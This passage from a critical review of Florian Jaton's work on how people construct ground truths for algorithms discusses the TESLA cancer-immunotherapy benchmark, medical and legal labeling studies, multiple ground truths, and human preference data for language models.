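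To make the examination practical, Jaton divides ground-truthing into three dimensions. Problematization is deciding what the algorithm should do, which includes the Group's decision that faces count. Databasing is collecting and preparing the data, which includes the Group's discussion of famous basketball players. Labeling is producing the targets, which includes choosing between rectangles and outlines. In each dimension, designers face what the philosopher William James called genuine options, choices that lead to different futures and that someone must make on the spot. A project is moral, in Jaton's sense, to the extent that its members notice these choices, explore the alternatives together and leave a record.

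His techno-moral graphs would display that record. Each documented hesitation adds one point on the axis for its dimension, and joining the totals on the three axes forms a triangle. A larger triangle indicates a more moral project. Jaton calls the graphs speculative and has tried them only on hypothetical projects. He also insists that readers consult the documents behind the points.

Readers would have to rely mostly on the documents, because a team that hesitated over 20 details and then built a harmful system would get a larger triangle than one that saw the danger at once and stopped. A project with six recorded hesitations about labels and none about anything else would get a triangle with no area. And if regulators required the graphs, as Jaton imagines, companies would have a reason to invent hesitations. A list of the alternatives a team considered, with its reasons, would keep most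 of the benefit without the score.

### Retrieving and creating

In *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, a 2024 essay for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Jaton applies his argument to generative AI. He grants that most of it rests on learning without labels, but points out that its developers still use targets for evaluation and that image generators also contain supervised parts that remove noise. The second point is weaker than it sounds, because developers can add the noise to existing pictures automatically. The correct output is then the original picture, and nobody has to label it, although people did make and select the pictures.

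The magazine published a supportive response, *How to Build Less Biased Algorithms* (2024), by a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Zurich who studies diagnostic AI for Alzheimer's disease. The researcher adds that scholars should study how people use a ground truth from case to case as well as how they built it, because measured accuracy depends on both. The response includes no new test of Jaton's argument.

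Jaton's most general statement in the essay is that algorithms "do not create so much as retrieve" what people have already supplied and defined, though they may repurpose it. He had put this more strongly in an interview for The Next Web's *Here's how algorithms are made* (2022), saying that algorithms "can only retrieve things that have already been defined".

Even ordinary classifiers fit this imperfectly. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), people who were shown a model's prediction next to the original ImageNet label now preferred the prediction on average, even though the models had learned from labels of this kind. The researchers also found that some of the apparent progress on ImageNet came from fitting the quirks of its labeling procedure, as Jaton would expect.

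Mathematics provides a clearer test. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The day after its release, following several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody had proved the conjecture before, so no dataset could have listed the proof as a target.

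People had still defined much of the task. Riemann posed the problem, others expressed it in Lean and fixed the rules of checking, and Alpöge guided the approach. But people can know how to check an answer without knowing the answer. For example, anyone can ask for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, and can check 83 × 97 without having known the factors. In Jaton's terms, people had done the problematization but not the labeling.

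Jaton could reply that the proof repurposes existing mathematics, as his 2024 wording allows. But human proofs do that too, so "retrieve" would no longer distinguish algorithms from mathematicians. The 2022 version is true only if "already defined" includes everything that follows from the axioms, and in that sense every theorem could be retrieved before anyone proved it.

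## Studies of other datasets that build on the article, 2020 to 2026

Jaton (2023), in *Groundwork for AI*, studied TESLA, a database that cancer researchers use to develop and compare prediction algorithms. The database depends on checking whether fragments of protein will provoke a patient's immune system. Each check takes months of laboratory work, and biologists may later question the result. Other researchers have followed the making of ground truths in hospitals, companies and courts, and some of them build on Jaton's 2017 article.

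### TESLA, a benchmark for cancer immunotherapy

Mutations in a tumor can produce protein fragments, called neoantigens, that healthy cells don't make. If a tumor cell displays a neoantigen on its surface, the immune system's T cells may recognize it and attack the cell. Two experimental treatments depend on finding the neoantigens that provoke a response. In one, doctors genetically modify a patient's T cells to target them, and in the other they select suitable T cells, multiply them and return them to the patient.

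Neoantigens differ from patient to patient, so doctors can't look them up in a catalog. They are also nearly impossible to detect directly, because the surface of a tumor cell carries hundreds of thousands of other fragments. Researchers instead compare genetic sequences from the tumor and healthy tissue, and use an algorithm to predict which fragments will provoke T cells.

By 2016 many teams had written such algorithms, but each team could judge its algorithm only by its own standards. One biostatistician told Jaton the general rule was that "your algorithm is better than the others because you know better how it works". The Parker Institute for Cancer Immunotherapy, a nonprofit that the Silicon Valley billionaire Sean Parker founded that year, set out to provide a shared benchmark. Jaton thinks the institute also had a strategic motive, since a widely used benchmark would secure it a place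 among established cancer centers.

Jaton reconstructed the project from published literature and interviews with 12 bioinformaticians who had taken part. The organizers ran it as a challenge, a competition in which several teams work on the same data. In most challenges the organizers already know the right answers, but here they used the teams' predictions to find them:

1. They enrolled 28 teams and in fall 2017 gave them genetic data from nine patients with metastatic melanoma or lung cancer.
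2. Each team had six weeks to predict neoantigens with its own algorithm. Twenty-five finished. Some proposed 50 candidates and others as many as 100,000.
3. The organizers couldn't afford to test them all. They kept, as far as possible, each team's top five and the candidates that appeared most often in the teams' top 50, which left 608.
4. Laboratories tested whether these candidates bound to the molecules that display fragments on cells, and whether T cells recognized them. Thirty-seven passed.
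5. In 2020 the consortium published its results in the journal *Cell* and put the dataset online.

According to Jaton's informants, the tests took about six months and cost $5 million to $10 million, or roughly $135,000 to $270,000 for each validated neoantigen. By comparison, the Group paid $1.19 to have each photograph labeled.

The way the organizers chose the 608 candidates complicates Jaton's thesis. The teams' algorithms existed before the ground truth, and a fragment could become a target only if at least one of them had ranked it highly. Some participants complained that the organizers had dropped promising candidates because too few other teams had listed them. Jaton reports the complaint but doesn't point out that the algorithms and the ground truth helped shape each other.

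This can affect later scores. Suppose a new algorithm proposes ten fragments for one of the nine patients. Four are on the validated list, two failed the tests, and nobody tested the other four. If evaluators count untested fragments as wrong, the algorithm's precision is 0.4. If they ignore them, it is 4/6, or 0.67. If all four would have passed, it should be 0.8. An algorithm that resembles the original 25 will propose fewer untested fragments, so counting those fragments as wrong favors it.

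The project also weakens Jaton's earlier claim that algorithms from different ground truths are not commensurable. The teams had built their algorithms on different assumptions and without a common reference, yet the organizers planned to rank them by how many of their candidates passed a shared test. The ranking is open to objection, but such a test evidently lets people compare algorithms that were not derived from it.

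### Why researchers kept using it

Scientists' understanding of the biology changed while the project was under way. In a passage that Jaton quotes, Westcott and colleagues objected in 2021 that T cells in advanced tumors often function poorly, so tests that rely on a patient's existing T cells can miss neoantigens that T cells might respond to after treatment. Conversely, a TESLA participant pointed out that a fragment can provoke T cells in the laboratory without being an effective target for treatment. The list of 37 may therefore leave out some clinically useful neoantigens and include others that have no clinical use.

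The same participant still called TESLA an important benchmark and used it to evaluate prediction software. Jaton attributes this mainly to the lack of an alternative. TESLA was the only large benchmark for the problem, replacing it would have meant repeating the expensive tests, and no standardized test yet took the new findings into account. Researchers also needed a large dataset to train their algorithms and show results to their funders. The organizers had also followed the best accepted methods of the time. Jaton thinks this put TESLA above an informal threshold for when practitioners consider a flawed dataset good enough.

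Jaton concludes from this that if we get the algorithms of our ground truths, "we get the ground truths of our organizations and metrological equipment", where "metrological equipment" means measuring equipment. This addition to his thesis is well supported, and it makes his 2017 advice to start with the ground truths look harder to follow. The Group could have changed its targets by giving its labelers new instructions, but anyone who wants different targets for neoantigens first needs a better laboratory test and millions of dollars.

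Jaton also writes that algorithms based on TESLA "can only reproduce" its version of neoantigens, and that no algorithm can transcend its ground truth. This claim is stronger than "to a certain extent", and he examines no trained algorithm to support it. An algorithm trained on TESLA might well identify a neoantigen that TESLA's tests missed, and a better test could confirm it. He also asks whether dependence on the benchmark might encourage researchers to play down contrary results. The worry is reasonable, but he gives no example of this, and the participant he quotes acknowledged the problem openly.

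### Hospitals, job interviews and courts

Medical ground truths usually rely on experts. In *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels*, Muller, Wolf and colleagues (2021) studied teams in which specialists do the labeling. They distinguished principled, iterative and improvisational design, and observed that the names and meanings of labels can change depending on who applies them. These specialists could therefore influence how the problem was defined, unlike the Group's online workers. Muller and colleagues don't cite Jaton's article, so their findings independently support his view that people negotiate the targets.

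For *Building truths in AI* (2020), Henriksen and Bechmann observed and interviewed people at a Scandinavian company that develops healthcare AI. They identified five practices, all of which showed how hard it was to turn a patient's unclear condition into one firm truth. In their view, the developers reinvented the existing truth, and healthcare practice with it, instead of discovering a better one. They warn that this may produce a world fitted to algorithms. This goes further than Jaton's thesis because it means a ground truth can also change the activity it is supposed to describe. However, the evidence comes from a single company.

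*Is AI Ground Truth Really ‘True’?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) provides the most direct evidence of the consequences of relying on expert labels. The researchers observed managers at a major US hospital as they evaluated five AI tools. All five had scored well against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations in practice. The labels recorded experts' conclusions, but not how experts deal with uncertainty in their daily work. This supports Jaton's point that a score measures agreement with a particular set of targets. The study doesn't show how often good scores mislead, and a tool can also perform poorly because a hospital has different patients or equipment.

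Many developers know about these limits. For *This ground truth is muddy anyway* (2025), Högberg interviewed 15 researchers and doctoral students in Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands who develop medical AI, and watched some of them at work. The study builds explicitly on Jaton's articles of 2017 and 2023. One researcher said that trusting the labels in a medical register was an assumption "you need to make". Another had neurologists paint the regions of the brain onto scans by hand, which could take a whole day per brain. A team working on breast cancer preferred data from elite hospitals, because in extreme cases one hospital's judgments could be four times as accurate as another's.

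One of Högberg's interviewees said that as long as the doctor's opinion is the ground truth, the machine can't be better than the doctor. The machine can't score higher than the doctor on that measure, but it may still be more accurate. If three doctors each judge 80% of cases correctly and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, or about 90% of cases, so an algorithm that learned to match the majority would outperform each doctor. But if the evaluators used only one doctor's answers as targets, even a perfect algorithm would score 80%.

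To get around this, the breast cancer team gave more weight to what had happened to a patient five years after a screening than to the radiologist's opinion at the time. If the radiologist saw nothing but the patient later developed cancer, the diagnosis can show that the image deserved a second look. People still choose the five-year period and decide what counts as cancer, but an algorithm can now find signs that no one had marked in the image. Jaton's statement that algorithms retrieve what people have already defined fits this case poorly.

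Jaton added organizations and equipment to the influences on an algorithm, and Högberg proposes adding people, standards and expertise. The interviews support all of these, but a longer list doesn't show which influence affects the algorithm most. To find that out, someone would have to change one and hold the others fixed.

Kang (2023), in *Ground Truth Tracings (GTT)*, offers a method for finding such influences, and Jaton describes his TESLA study as a practical application of it. Kang interviewed people in the machine listening industry, which sells software that analyzes voices. His method traces each step developers take to turn something like a voice into numbers that a program can use as a reference. One product was supposed to predict from a candidate's voice whether they would fit into a team. To train it, somebody must decide which employees fit, and that depends on the team and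 on who is asked. Kang concludes that the system isn't feasible. His argument is persuasive for "fit" as a general quality, but he didn't measure the product's accuracy. A company could replace fit with something it can record, such as whether a person stays for two years, and then test whether voices predict that. Buyers would need to know that this product was narrower.

*Ground-truth is law* (Girard-Chanudet, 2025) draws on fieldwork from 2020 to 2024 at two sites in the French justice system, the supreme court and the Ministry of Justice. It shows that work on formal concepts persists even though machine learning programs learn from examples instead of rules. This work has moved, largely out of sight, into preparing the data, where people define categories and decide which passages belong to them. *Qui prend soin des algorithmes ?* (Girard-Chanudet, 2026) adds that mostly women do this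 annotation at the court, and describes it as a silent form of care for the data, the algorithms and the people whom the algorithms will affect.

Girard-Chanudet's talk *The algorithmic Arc of Work* was part of a 2026 conference panel that Jaton helped to convene. Tempini, Savolainen and colleagues wrote in the call for papers, *Ground truths and the epistemology of AI*, that they especially welcomed new theories and methods "rather than purely diagnostic critique". By then researchers had shown many times that people construct ground truths, and the convenors wanted to know what else developers could do.

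### Building more than one ground truth

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) adopt Jaton's 2017 definition of ground truths in *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, a paper addressed to the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings. They want dataset makers to document the choices behind a dataset, state where it is reliable, and build several ground truths for the same problem so that researchers can compare the results.

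Their examples show that choices made in building a dataset can have lasting effects. In the 1990s the makers of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, shrank its images from 128 × 128 pixels to 28 × 28 because computers were weak. Thousands of digit classifiers still accept only the smaller size. The makers of a widely used mushroom dataset put species of unknown edibility in the poisonous class and kept no record of which ones they were.

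Research on Mars's terrain provides the clearest example of two ground truths for one problem. A team trained a model to sort the planet's surface into 14 types of terrain, and it was right 74% of the time. The team then assigned the same pixels to five broader classes and trained a new model, which was right 92% of the time. Högberg and colleagues say that neither ground truth is the right one until someone specifies what it will be used for. Mission planners choosing a landing site, for example, would have to decide which distinctions they need and how much error they can accept.

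The second classifier could score higher without being better at classifying patches of Mars, because its broader scheme merges types that the first one has to tell apart. If the first classifier labeled 100 patches and got 26 wrong, and 18 of those mistakes confused types that the broader scheme merges, its answers would be 92% correct when translated into the five classes, without retraining. Högberg and colleagues don't say how much of the real gain came from merging. If each broad class is simply a group of the original ones, researchers can find out by translating the first classifier's answers and scoring both classifiers on the five classes. Algorithms from the two ground truths can still be compared on the broader classes, even though their targets differ.

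The position paper also answers four objections, including that datasets are the best available representations of natural facts and so are not constructed. Högberg and colleagues reply that other choices would have produced other datasets. This is true, but a constructed dataset can still be right or wrong about nature. Högberg and colleagues themselves ask whether the mushroom labels contain errors, which is possible only if a mushroom is poisonous or harmless regardless of its label. Their contrast between a human construction and an objective truth is therefore too sharp, though their practical advice doesn't depend on it.

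They point out that experts disagree with each other and even with their own earlier judgments. Contradictory labels can't all be correct, so this is enough to answer the view that experts or crowds simply register the truth. There may still be a fact to find, and for some tumors a later diagnosis can establish it.

Högberg and colleagues argue that more data would not solve the problem, because nothing can eliminate the dependence on choices. They are probably right, but a developer needs to know whether the remaining choices change a decision. Comparing several ground truths could show this, and sometimes the decision will stay the same. Högberg and colleagues cite the ImageNet replication by Recht and colleagues as a model for such comparisons. They mention the large change in accuracy but not that the ranking of the models hardly changed, which matters to anyone who only wants to pick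 the best model.

The last objection is that all this takes too much work. Högberg and colleagues say the work is necessary and that the effort should be weighed against the harm of overestimating a system. This is convincing for documentation, because writing down how one treated the mushrooms of unknown edibility takes almost no effort. It is less convincing for building several ground truths. Regrouping the labels of Martian terrain is cheap, but a second TESLA might cost another $5 million to $10 million. They also don't discuss the risk that researchers with several ground truths could report only the one on which their own algorithm outperforms the others. Publishing the choice of ground truths before running the tests would reduce that risk.

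### Language models and human preferences

Developers often adjust language models with human preference data. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and developers train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Högberg and colleagues treat selecting these people as part of constructing a ground truth. They cite Ouyang and colleagues, who hired 40 contractors to align a version of GPT-3 and warned that the contractors did not represent everyone who would use the model or be affected by it.

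Jaton's thesis fits the reward model well, since people marked the preferred answer in every pair it learned from. It fits the language model less well, because that model can write answers no contractor saw. The contractors' preferences still influence which answers it tends to write, but measuring how strongly would require experiments, and the position paper includes none.

Researchers also disagree about whose values the labels reflect. Arzberger and colleagues (2026) write that annotators' value judgments, which depend on their experiences, culture and identity, drive alignment. Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Discipline and Label*, put more weight on the companies that order the labels. In their account, Western clients use instructions to impose social categories on workers who mostly live in poorer countries and can rarely object. They cite Jaton's 2021 book in only one sentence,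 for the general point that people construct ground truths. Recruiting more varied annotators would help if Arzberger and colleagues are right, but would achieve little if the instructions largely determine the labels. One could test this by giving the same instructions to different groups, and different instructions to the same group, and measuring which changes the labels more.

Researchers also dispute what to do when annotators disagree. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025, starting from 30,897 records. They criticize treating disagreement as technical noise and call the result a "consensus trap". The 2007 saliency dataset is an early example, since its makers discarded the pictures on which labelers disagreed too much. Perspectivism, an alternative approach, keeps the differing labels as information. In *What Does Perspectivism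 Mean?*, Valette (2024) criticizes this approach on ethical and methodological grounds, partly by examining what its supporters mean by truth.

Even when a dataset keeps all the labels, developers must still choose how the model behaves. If 60% of annotators find an answer acceptable and 40% find it offensive, developers must decide whether the model should give that answer, give it only to some users, or add a warning.
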